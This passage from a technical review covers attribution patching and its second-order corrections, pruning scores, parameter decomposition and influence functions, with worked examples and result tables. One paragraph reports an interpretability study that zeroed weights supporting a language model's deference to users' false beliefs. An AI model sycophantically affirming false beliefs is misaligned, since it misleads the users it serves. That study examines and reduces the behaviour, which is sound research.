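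In the softmax example from the section on attribution patching, the second-order term is far from the linear estimate's actual error. When the gap between two attention scores falls from 6 to −2, the linear estimate of the change in attention weight is −0.020 and the true change is −0.878. The second-order term is −0.079, which gives a reliability score of about 4. The score correctly marks the estimate as unreliable, but adding the second-order term only brings the estimate to −0.098, about a ninth of the true change. When the gap rises from −2 to 6, the linear estimate is 0.840 and the true change is 0.878. The second-order term is 2.56, so the score is about 3, a false alarm. Adding the correction would raise a nearly correct estimate to 3.40, which is impossible because an attention weight cannot exceed 1.

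Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error exceeded 50%. Flagging scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the bad estimates, but it flagged 40% of all estimates, and only 36% of those flagged were bad. A randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time. This rose above 97% when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, so the score works much better for the components people usually care about.

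Attribution patching ranked the GPT-2 head that detects repeated names 27th instead of 7th. This head had a score of 1.32. The correction raised its rank to 12th and its estimated effect from 0.174 to 0.404, still below the exact effect of 0.765.

Zhang and Wang propose screening every component with attribution patching and correcting only those with high scores. On GPT-2's name task, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting everything with 28% of the computation. That figure seems to leave out the computation needed for the scores. Scoring a component requires the second-order term, which already provides its one-step correction. The scores can still help decide which components to patch exactly.

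### Taking several smaller steps

When the step is too long for one correction, Zhang and Wang divide it into K equal parts. They compute the gradient and the second-order term at the start of each part, then add up the K estimated changes. The bound on the remaining error falls from L₃‖δ‖³/6 to L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²), so doubling the number of parts cuts it to a quarter. In the softmax example that went from 0.840 to 3.40, using five parts gives an estimate of 0.907, close to the true 0.878.

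The table shows their results for attention heads, using the same measure of error as before.

| Model and task | Linear estimate | One correction | Five parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.53% | 9.07% | 6.58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
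| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.57% | 35.79% | 32.06% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

On names, five parts removed most of the error in four of the five models. In Pythia-410M, the single correction overshot and more than doubled the error, while five parts left the error only slightly below its original level. On facts, five parts removed just over a fifth of the error in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, and less than a tenth in the other three models.

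Curvature probably doesn't explain the error that remains on facts. Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients on one head at a time, which should converge to the exact effect of patching that head. With ten points, it left an error of 40.57% in Gemma-2-2B and 63.91% in Pythia-410M, almost the same as the error left by the five-part correction. On names in Pythia-410M, using 35 points instead of 10 raised the error from 17.26% to 18.47%. The two methods may therefore have converged to the effect of a slightly different patch, possibly because the estimates and the exact patches covered different token positions. Adding points for a single head until its estimate stops changing would show whether it still differs from the exact effect.

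On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, circuits built with the five-part correction had a circuit performance ratio of 1.76 for names and 1.33 for multiple choice in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Circuits built by patching each edge exactly scored 1.21 and 0.85, so, as with GIM, more accurate estimates of single patches can't explain the higher scores.

Taking second derivatives along the path may not be worth the effort either. Taking the gradient at the midpoint of each part gives an error bound of L₃‖δ‖³/(24K²), a quarter of the bound for the second-order method, and needs no Hessian–vector product. Zhang and Wang found that the second-order method with five parts tied with ten-point integrated gradients on seven of nine tasks and did better on the other two. Zhang and colleagues later found that gradients at four well-chosen points were as accurate as the five-part second-order method on the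 name task and took less than half as long.

### Networks with kinks

Second derivatives can miss the error completely in networks built from ReLUs. In the earlier example of max(0, x − 10) at x = 10.1, the linear estimate for setting x to zero is −10.1, but the true change is −0.1. The second derivative is zero everywhere except the kink at x = 10, so the second-order term is zero. The reliability score is also zero, which would normally indicate a perfect estimate.

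The Taylor formula assumes a gradient that changes smoothly, but here the gradient jumps. The error of the linear estimate depends on the size of each jump and how much of the step remains after it. On the way down from 10.1, the slope changes by 1 at the kink with 10 of the step left, which accounts for the whole error of 10. Derivatives at the starting point contain no information about a kink further along.

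A common workaround is to replace each ReLU with softplus, the smooth curve (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), which gets closer to the ReLU as β grows. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) does this while keeping the trained weights fixed. *SmoothHess* (2023) instead smooths the network's output by averaging it over random Gaussian changes to the input. Both methods make the Hessian nonzero, but it then describes the smoothed function rather than the original network.

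Even with smoothing, estimates over a long step can still be wrong. With β = 1, the smoothed version of the example falls by 0.74 when x goes from 10.1 to zero. The linear estimate is −5.30 and the second-order term is +12.72, so the corrected estimate is a rise of 7.42. Smoothing gives the function curvature at the starting point, but that curvature is concentrated near the kink, and the correction treats it as constant over the whole step.

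In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) replace the ReLUs with softplus and average second derivatives along a path from a baseline. They show why averaging is needed with a network that gives a high output when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network is flat at all four combinations of inputs, so the Hessian is zero at each, even though the inputs interact strongly. For a single softplus layer, they prove that the number of points needed along the path grows at most with β², where β sets the sharpness of the softplus. A sharper softplus stays closer to the original network but may need many more points.

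The language models that Zhang and Wang tested use smooth activation functions, so this problem mainly concerns ReLU networks such as older image classifiers. They also tested sparse autoencoder features, whose encoder has a sharp threshold. The correction reduced the average error by 81–86%, but the linear estimates already had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects. The threshold may have caused so little error because a patch to a feature starts after it.

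### Learning the error from exact patches

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, is the method mentioned earlier that corrects estimates using a few exact patches. On a single prompt, it works as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron in a layer with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
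3. Patch eight neurons from each group exactly, 64 in total, and subtract each estimate from the exact effect.
4. Add the median of these 64 errors to the estimates for all unmeasured neurons.
5. Patch another 192 neurons exactly, choosing those with the largest estimates.

The median works better than the mean because a few neurons have very large errors. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.204. Adding the mean would make most of the other estimates worse. The median did better in all nine combinations of model and task that Zhang and colleagues tested.

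The method helps when most of the unmeasured errors have the same sign and a similar size. The shared correction must also help more than using the 64 sampled patches on the largest estimates would have. In Gemma-2-9B, the sample captured 96–97% of the benefit of the best possible shared correction, and the method reduced error by 17–26% compared with using the same time on the largest estimates. The reduction was 11–24% in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B.

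Every exact effect subtracts the same clean output, so rounding errors could have produced the shared error. Zhang and colleagues checked this by recalculating the final outputs at higher precision. The gains shrank when they kept the original corrections, in one case from 17.5% to 8.2%, but mostly returned when they refitted the corrections to the more precise measurements. The shared error therefore seems real.

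They also compared Guided-AP with the derivative methods on 30 prompts per task in Gemma-2-9B. The table shows the results for the name task. The error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| One second-order correction for 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
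| Five second-order parts for 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Exact patches of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.24 |

Applying the five-part correction to 256 neurons took longer than patching the entire layer exactly. The derivative methods were also at a disadvantage in accuracy because they left the other 14,080 estimates unchanged, while Guided-AP adjusted all of them. The improvement is small in absolute terms, since the linear estimates were off by only about 1.5%.

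Whether the method saves time depends on the accuracy needed. To get the average error on names below 1%, Guided-AP took 2.08 seconds per layer, while exact patches of the largest estimates took 16.37. On subject–verb agreement, exact patches alone reached the same target in 0.43 seconds, faster than Guided-AP's 1.25. On facts, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.20%.

To correct average effects over many prompts, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact patches across 50 prompts and averaged the errors for each attention head. They then added these averages to the estimates for 100 other prompts, which produced the reductions of 75–79% on facts. Averaging the exact effects alone, without the linear estimates, gave 6 to 15 times as much error, because the exact measurements covered only some heads on some prompts.

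The correction improves a head's average estimate only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large. The choice of the 1,600 patches can violate this condition. They patched heads with large estimates first, so they measured each head's errors on the prompts where it seemed most important, and its errors on other prompts may differ. They suggest that this selection bias caused the 52% increase in error on names in Qwen2.5-7B. Where the correction did help, they project that an analysis would need about 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the initial measurements used.

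## Estimating the effect of removing weights

Much of the research on removing weights comes from pruning, which makes a trained network smaller or faster by deleting the parts that matter least. Pruning requires an estimate of how much each deletion would raise the loss. Curvature is often the main term in this estimate, because training drives the gradient of the loss towards zero, which makes the first-order term small.

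### Why the linear estimate vanishes

Deleting a weight w means setting it to zero, which is a step of −w. If L is the loss and h is its second derivative with respect to w, the Taylor formula gives

L(0) − L(w) ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w + ½hw²

At a minimum of the average training loss, the gradient is zero, since otherwise a small change to the weights would lower the loss. The linear estimate is then zero for every weight, including those whose removal would greatly increase the loss.

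*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990) therefore scored each weight by ½hw² and deleted those with the lowest scores. The method assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss is nearly quadratic and that the effects of separate deletions add up. Because of the last assumption, it needs only the diagonal of the Hessian, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. In a digit-recognition network with 2,578 weights, the sum of the scores matched the actual rise in loss for about the first 800 deletions, after which the loss rose faster than predicted. With retraining, the network could lose about 1,500 weights with almost no change in performance.

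At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient of the average loss is zero, but the gradient on a single prompt can be large if the gradients on other examples cancel it. Other measures of behaviour, such as the difference between two answers' logits, also generally have a nonzero gradient there. The linear estimate can therefore still be useful for studying what a weight does on particular prompts.

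KL divergence from the original output is an exception because its gradient is zero on every prompt. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) derives the term that remains, ½δᵀFδ. F is the Fisher information matrix, which averages products of log-probability gradients over the model's own predictions. It gives the curvature of the divergence using only first derivatives.

### Two weights and two examples

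Suppose a model predicts w₁ + w₂ for every input. The target is 4 for example A and 2 for example B, and the loss is half the squared error. Let w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, so that the prediction is 3, which minimizes the average loss. The gradient with respect to either weight is −1 on A and +1 on B, and every second derivative is 1.

| Deleted weight | Example | Linear estimate | Curvature term | Actual change in loss |
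|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | A | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| w₁ | B | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| w₂ | A | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| w₂ | B | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Averaged over the examples, the linear estimates are zero and the curvature terms equal the true increases in loss, 2 and 0.5. On a single example, both the linear and curvature terms matter. Deleting both weights raises the average loss by 4.5, which is 2 more than the sum of the separate effects. The extra 2 is w₁w₂ times the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian, which Optimal Brain Damage leaves out. This interaction can have the opposite sign. Weights of 4 and −1 give the same predictions, but deleting them separately raises the loss by 8 and 0.5, while deleting both raises it by only 4.5.

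Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used the whole Hessian and adjusted the remaining weights after each deletion. They found that, in a small network trained to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on, only their method deleted the correct weights every time. But deleting a weight and adjusting the others is a different intervention from deletion alone. In the example, deleting w₁ and raising w₂ to 3 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the measured effect of removing w₁ is zero. This is the right answer for compressing the model, but it doesn't show what w₁ did in the original model.

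### Averaging over examples

The signed average of the linear estimates is zero for both weights in the table. Averaging absolute values gives 2 for w₁ and 1 for w₂, and averaging squares gives 4 and 1. Each method hides something:

- A signed average hides weights that help on some examples and hurt on others.
- An average of absolute values reveals those weights, but not whether deleting them would raise or lower the loss.
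- An average of squares also loses the sign, and a few examples can dominate it. An effect of 10 on one example in ten has the same average size as an effect of 1 on all ten, but its average square is ten times as large.

Opposite effects on different examples can cancel when a score averages them before taking the absolute value. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) describes a common score for neurons that does this for each weight. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) takes the absolute value on each example when scoring attention heads to avoid this.

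The average squares in the example are exactly twice the curvature terms. The same relation holds when the loss is a negative log-probability and the model's probabilities match the data, because the average squared gradient then equals the curvature. The squared loss in the example behaves the same way because the average squared error is 1. A squared first-order score therefore estimates the second-order term with little compute, and it can rank weights at a minimum, where the linear estimate of the average effect is useless.

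### Tests on image classifiers

*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) tested first-order scores by deleting whole feature maps, the outputs of individual image filters. The researchers multiplied each activation in a map by its gradient, averaged the products over the map, took the absolute value and averaged over examples. If the signed scores are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is about 0.8σ, so it is still informative when the signed average is zero.

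In one test, researchers deleted each of the 4,224 feature maps in a bird classifier, one at a time, and ranked the maps by the absolute change in loss. Within layers, the average Spearman correlation with this ranking was 0.73 for the first-order score, 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage and 0.27 for the size of the weights. Across the whole network, the first-order score's correlation was only 0.14, but rescaling the scores in each layer raised it to 0.73. On another classifier, Optimal Brain Damage had a higher correlation across the whole network than the rescaled first-order score (0.72 versus 0.55).

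Some of the disagreement may come from the order of averaging and taking absolute values rather than from linearization error. The estimates were averages of absolute values, while the exact measure was the absolute value of an average, as in the attribution patching study by Kramár and colleagues.

*Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) used squared scores and obtained closer agreement. For ResNet-101, a much deeper classifier, the scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.965 and a Pearson correlation of 0.925 with the measured effects across layers. Weight size had correlations of 0.587 and 0.376.

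The results depended heavily on where they measured the gradient. In a smaller network, the Spearman correlation for one group of layers was 0.955 when they scaled each map just after batch normalization and 0.275 when they scaled it just before. Batch normalization divides a map by its standard deviation across a batch of images, so halving the map beforehand has almost no effect on the result, and the gradient is close to zero. But setting the map to zero removes it entirely. This mismatch probably explains the low correlation, and it resembles the LayerNorm problem in attribution patching.

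### Weights, heads and layers in language models

The evidence for language models is patchier. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that removing certain single weights degrades some models by orders of magnitude, but not others. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) finds that existing measures based on weight size or gradients miss many of the most damaging parameters. This is a serious problem for anyone using those measures to filter parameters, but it is weaker evidence against the linear estimate, which multiplies the gradient by the weight.

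Testing a weight exactly, by running the model with and without it, also shows which tokens it matters for. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes measuring the KL divergence between the two runs' predictions at every token. This can reveal a weight that matters for only a few tokens, which an average over the text could hide.

For larger components, noise in the gradient can matter as much as curvature. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) used attribution patching to predict the effect of replacing components with their average activations in small transformers. The predictions were poor near the end of training, because the gradient on one batch is then small and mostly noise. Integrated gradients corrected the predictions, as it is guaranteed to when only one component moves along the path.

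Exact measurements can be noisy too. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing an attention head sometimes causes a huge rise in loss on a few examples. The pruning method uses the median loss over several subsamples to keep these spikes from distorting the ranking, but the median could also understate the importance of a head that is essential in rare cases.

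*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) compares the size of each component's gradient with the effect of removing that component from small transformers. Removing some components with small gradients, mostly in later layers, had large effects, while removing some with large gradients in earlier layers had small effects. Removing these large-gradient components together did 14 times as much damage as predicted from removing each one separately. Both figures come from actually removing the components, so a better estimate of each separate removal wouldn't close the gap.

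### Why errors grow with the size of the group

If n weights change, the second-order term contains n diagonal entries and n(n − 1)/2 interactions between pairs. Suppose the model from the worked example had ten weights, all equal to 1, and fitted its data as well as possible. Deleting one weight would raise the average loss by 0.5, so adding the effects of ten separate deletions would give a predicted rise of 5, but deleting all ten together would raise the loss by 50. If the interactions have mixed signs, they partly cancel, and the error from adding individual effects grows more slowly as more weights are deleted.

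*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) gives an exact formula for the interaction between edits to two layers. Let f(s, t) be the output after a fraction s of the first edit and a fraction t of the second. The effect of both edits minus the sum of their separate effects is

∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂²f/∂s∂t ds dt

In the two-weight example, the mixed derivative of the average loss is 2 everywhere, which gives the missing 2. In a deep network, it can vary as the weights move to zero, so its value at the original weights may give a poor estimate.

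Researchers often reduce this error by deleting a few components at a time and recalculating the scores. When Molchanov and colleagues (2019) removed 10,000 neurons from ResNet-101 in one step, the error rate after retraining was 25.3%, compared with 24.6% when they removed neurons gradually. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) describes a similar procedure for attention heads in Gemma-2 2B, recalculating the scores after removing 20% of the heads. Recalculation accounts for components already removed, but not for interactions among components removed in the same batch.

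One can also use the scores only to choose a group of weights, then measure the effect of removing them together. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, zeroed a tiny set of weights that supported a model's deference to users' false beliefs. Deference fell sharply and performance on other tasks stayed largely intact, but the model also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. These results don't depend on the weights' separate effects summing to their joint effect.

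The linear estimate can stay accurate even when many weights change. One training update changes all of a model's weights slightly. After an early phase of training, *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a correlation close to 1.0 between the estimated and actual changes in each token's loss for such updates. The total step is short, so interactions between the weight changes stay small.

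Replacing weights can also change them less than deleting them does. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies the weights of one head or neuron from a fine-tuned model into the original. The linear estimate multiplies the weight change made by fine-tuning by the original model's gradient. The paper uses this estimate to screen neurons, and measures the exact effect of the replacement for heads and the most promising neurons. The exact effect shows what fine-tuning added to a component, which may differ greatly from what the model would lose without that component.

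### Parameter decomposition with gradient scores

A network's useful parts may not correspond to single weights, heads or layers. Parameter decomposition instead writes the weights as a sum of learned components, each of which can span many weights, and looks for the few needed on each input.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. Their method trains the components to add up to the original weights and to be as simple as possible. For each batch of inputs, it also repeats these steps:

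1. Compute the gradient of each output with respect to the weights.
2. Use the gradient to estimate the importance of each component.
3. Run the network with only the highest-scoring components.
4. Adjust those components so that the outputs match the original network's.

The method used gradients because testing every combination of components exactly would take too many forward passes. A set of 100 components has about 10³⁰ combinations. The method recovered the known structure of several toy networks with small errors, but it needed careful tuning, and each component took as much memory as the whole network.

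Braun and colleagues suspected that inaccurate gradient scores, for example from a saturated softmax, made the method less robust. Such an error would also affect training, because an important component might be left out of the reduced network. Another possible cause was the number of components to keep, which the user had to choose. In one toy network, the method split a weight matrix into 100 components when it should probably have found a single large one, and the developers later blamed this on a poor choice of that number.

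### Learning which components can go

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) dropped both the gradient scores and the fixed number of components. They used much less memory by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. For each input, small auxiliary networks then predict each subcomponent's causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1.

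During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1, then runs the network. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. The training loss penalizes both changes in the output and high values of g, so a subcomponent therefore keeps a high g only if shrinking it would change the output. Each test is a real forward pass, so saturation can't hide a large effect, although the method still uses gradients to train the auxiliary networks.

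Causal importance does not estimate the effect of removing one subcomponent. If either of two subcomponents is enough to produce the right output, removing one has no effect. But they can't both have g = 0, because some random masks would then shrink both and change the output. Conversely, if the effects of two subcomponents cancel, both count as important, even though removing them together would change nothing.

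In a toy network that represents five features with two numbers, the new method found components with 99% of the correct length, compared with about 90% for the earlier method. It also worked on a three-layer toy network where the earlier method had performed poorly. Since Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey changed the scores, the selection rule and the form of the components at the same time, these results don't show how much of the improvement came from dropping gradient scores.

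Random masks can miss harmful combinations. Suppose there are 10,000 supposedly unimportant subcomponents, half of which add 0.01 each to an output and half of which subtract 0.01 each. Shrinking each by a random amount typically changes the output by about 0.3. Removing only the positive ones lowers it by 50, but random sampling would almost never produce that combination.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds masks optimized to do as much damage as possible. The paper applies this method, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and finds about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were important at each token. With random masks, the prediction loss was 2.84, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original model had already reached 2.84 after about 27%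 of its training compute, so the gap is larger than it may look.

The adversarial tests were harder to pass. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 optimization steps and 25.3 after 160. Many subcomponents that seemed unnecessary were therefore unsafe to remove in some combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but a divergence of 25 means the output barely resembles the original. They still use gradients to find damaging masks and to trace how subcomponents affect one another, but not to decide which subcomponents are needed for an output.

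## Influence functions and the models for which they work

Unlike deleting a weight, deleting a training example changes a model only if it is trained again. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to find data points with an unusual effect on an estimate, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They suit models such as linear and logistic regression, where the training loss has a single minimum and training can reach it.

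### Deriving the estimate

Let Lᵢ(θ) be the loss on example i when the model has parameters θ, and let R(θ) be the average loss over all N examples. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimize R. The estimated effect of removing an example z follows in six steps:

1. Add εL_z(θ) to R(θ), and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimize the sum. At ε = 0 this is the trained model, and at ε = −1/N the example has no weight left.
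2. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇L_z(θ(ε)) = 0.
3. Differentiate this condition with respect to ε. If H is the Hessian of R and H_z is the Hessian of L_z, the result is (H + εH_z) · dθ/dε + ∇L_z = 0.
4. Set ε to 0, which removes H_z, and solve for dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L_z(θ̂).
5. Multiply by the change in ε, which is −1/N. The estimated change in the parameters is (1/N) H⁻¹∇L_z(θ̂).
6. Take the dot product with the gradient of the loss on a test example. The estimated change in the test loss is (1/N) ∇L_test(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇L_z(θ̂).

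The estimate relies on two linearizations. Step 5 assumes that the parameters move at a constant rate as the example loses its weight, and step 6 assumes that the test loss is linear in the parameters. The inverse Hessian accounts for how the other examples limit the parameter change. In a direction where a small move would sharply raise their loss, the curvature is high, so the estimated change is small.

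The derivation also needs a unique minimum, since otherwise θ(ε) could refer to several different models. Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, note that a convex loss with a penalty on the squared weights always has one. Training must also have converged. If it stopped early, the gradient of R is not zero, and further training would move the parameters even if no data were removed, which the formula does not account for.

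Finally, H must exist and have an inverse. A direction with no curvature would make the estimate infinite or undefined, so people often add a small positive constant, called damping, to the diagonal of H. Damping changes the estimate most in flat directions. Where the curvature is 0.001, damping of 0.01 makes the estimated change 11 times smaller.

The Hessian is usually too large to invert directly, so Koh and Liang solve Hs = ∇L_test for the vector s, using only Hessian–vector products. They do this once per test example, and each training example then needs only its own gradient and one dot product with s. For large models, people solve the system only roughly, and Sun and Valaee point out that this adds further error to an estimate that is already approximate.

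### The mean of ten numbers

The first linearization causes an error even in a very simple model. Suppose training fits a single number θ to ten values, and the loss on each is half its squared distance from θ. The total loss is lowest when θ is their mean. If the mean is 5 and one of the values is 15, removing that value leaves nine that add up to 35, so the mean becomes 3.89, a shift of −1.11.

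For the estimate, H is 1 and the gradient of the removed value's loss is 5 − 15 = −10, so the estimated shift is −10/10 = −1.00. The loss is exactly quadratic, but the minimum does not move in proportion to the weight:

θ(ε) = (5 + 15ε) / (1 + ε)

As one of ten values loses weight, the other nine make up a growing share of the total weight, so each equal reduction moves the mean slightly more than the last.

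The second linearization can cause an error in the opposite direction. If the test value is 3, its loss falls from 2 to 0.395 when the mean moves to 3.89, a change of −1.605. The gradient of the test loss is 2, so the full estimate is 2 × (−1.00) = −2.00. This overstates the fall in loss, even though the estimated shift in the mean is too small.

### Leverage

Least-squares regression predicts y as xᵀθ, where x is a list of input features. Let A be the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all examples, and let rᵢ be the residual, the observed y minus the prediction. The influence estimate for removing example i is −A⁻¹xᵢrᵢ. The exact change has the same form but uses the curvature of the remaining examples:

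−(A − xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ

The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for inverting a matrix after a change of this kind, relates the two:

true change = influence estimate / (1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = xᵢᵀA⁻¹xᵢ

The number hᵢ is the example's leverage, which lies between 0 and 1 and is high when few other examples constrain the model in the same direction. In the mean of ten numbers, each number has a leverage of 0.1, so dividing the estimate of −1.00 by 1 − 0.1 gives the true change of −1.11. At a leverage of 0.9, the estimate is a tenth of the true change.

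A line through the origin fitted to nine points at (1, 1) and a tenth at (9, 0) has a slope of 0.1. The tenth point has a leverage of 81/90 = 0.9. Removing it raises the slope to 1, a change of 0.9, but the influence estimate of that change is only 0.09. The estimate is too small because it depends on the point's gradient, which is proportional to its residual. Including the point in the fit pulls the line towards it and leaves a residual of only −0.9, whereas a line fitted to the other nine points would miss it by 9.

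Leverage can also reverse a ranking. If one example has an estimate of 2 and a leverage of 0.1, and another has an estimate of 1 and a leverage of 0.9, the true changes are about 2.2 and 10.

Leverage in logistic regression is similar, but each example is weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* compares two estimates of how much an example's own loss rises when that example is removed from the training data.

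In that 2026 paper, the influence estimate is proportional to h, and a more accurate estimate that updates the Hessian is proportional to h/(1 − h).

When A is invertible, the leverages in least squares add up to the number of parameters, d, so their average is d/N. With a hundred examples per parameter, the correction is usually about 1%. With two examples per parameter, the average leverage is 0.5, and a typical estimate is about half the true effect. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) describes the same distinction for a wider class of linear models. If N grows while d stays fixed, the effect of removing an example approaches its influence function, which depends only on that example, but if N and d are comparable, the effect also depends on all the other examples. A formula that uses the Hessian of the remaining examples is still accurate in the second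 case, because its error shrinks faster than the effect itself.

### Removing many examples

The effect of removing a group is harder to estimate for two reasons. The first is that removing more data means extrapolating further from the original fit. If k of N values are removed from a mean, the true shift is N/(N − k) times the first-order estimate, so removing half the data produces twice the estimated shift.

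The second is that similar examples can substitute for each other. Suppose we replace the point at x = 9 with nine identical points at x = 3 and y = 0. The slope is again 0.1. Removing one copy raises it by 0.0111, close to the estimate of 0.0100, because the other eight still keep the slope low. Removing all nine raises it by 0.9, while the nine estimates add up to only 0.09, because the group has a leverage of 0.9 even though each copy has a leverage of 0.1.

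In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) expected problems like this and tried to cause them. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups from each, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. Many groups consisted of similar examples, such as those in one cluster, or of examples with large estimated effects in the same direction. The estimated effects often differed greatly in size from the true effects, but the Spearman correlations between the two were between 0.89 and 0.99.

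The estimates were usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. A convex loss lies above its tangent line, so linearizing it exaggerates decreases in the loss, as with the test value of 3 in the earlier example. This exaggeration can outweigh the underestimated change in the parameters.

The ranking also held for naturally occurring groups. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing one worker's examples was 0.77–0.86, depending on the genre. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict the estimated effect of removing those examples.

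But such good rankings aren't guaranteed. Koh and colleagues constructed data for which the influence estimate and a more accurate estimate had opposite signs. They also constructed groups with very different leverages, each containing copies of a single example, and got a low correlation.

### Newton steps and rescaled estimates

The more accurate estimate in those tests was a Newton step. It starts from the trained parameters, approximates the loss on the remaining examples by a quadratic function, and jumps to the minimum of that function. If T is the set of removed examples, the estimated change is

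(Σ_{i∉T} Hᵢ)⁻¹ Σ_{i∈T} ∇Lᵢ(θ̂)

where Hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss on example i. The influence estimate is the same except that its first sum covers all the examples, because step 4 of the derivation drops the removed example's curvature. A Newton step is exact for least squares. In the logistic regression tests by Koh and colleagues, it was close to the true effect on most datasets, even where the influence estimate was far off.

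A Newton step for a group of examples needs a new inverse Hessian for every group. Influence estimates reuse one inverse and add up across examples, so finding the group with the largest estimated effect only requires sorting. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) keeps this advantage by calculating a Newton step for each example separately and adding the results. In logistic regression, this means dividing each influence estimate by one minus the example's leverage.

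Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on five tasks involving images, emails and sounds, using logistic regression on word counts or features from existing models. They removed 0.1–5% of the examples and retrained. The rescaled estimates were mostly close to the true effects, while the ordinary ones were typically too small. The size of the improvement is hard to state because the results appear in scatter plots without average errors. The improvement was clearest in telling cats from dogs, with 2,048 features and 9,600 images, where influence functions got even the order of the groups wrong. Errors remained for the sound task, which had 512 features and only 1,600 recordings.

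Two further tests fit the leverage explanation. As they trained a 512-feature classifier on fewer film reviews, the influence estimates got worse, while the rescaled ones stayed accurate for longer. When they increased the penalty on large weights, which lowers every example's leverage, the two sets of estimates converged. Similar leverages would also explain the high correlations that Koh and colleagues found, because rescaling would then enlarge every estimate by about the same factor and leave their order largely unchanged.

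Rescaling corrects for each example's own leverage but not for overlap within a group. The proof that rescaled estimates stay close to a Newton step therefore assumes that different examples affect the model in nearly perpendicular directions. This assumption fails for copies of an example, which affect the model in the same direction. Rubinstein and Hopkins later proposed double rescaling, which also multiplies the total by N/(N − k). The table shows all four methods' estimates for the earlier examples, each as a share of the true change.

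| Removed | Influence function | Rescaled | Doubly rescaled | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The point at x = 9 | 10% | 100% | 111% | 100% |
| All nine copies at x = 3 | 10% | 11% | 22% | 100% |
| 50 of 100 values in a mean | 50% | 51% | 101% | 100% |

Double rescaling nearly fixes the mean, where the main problem is the amount of data removed. Only the Newton step handles the copies.

### When a Newton step is accurate

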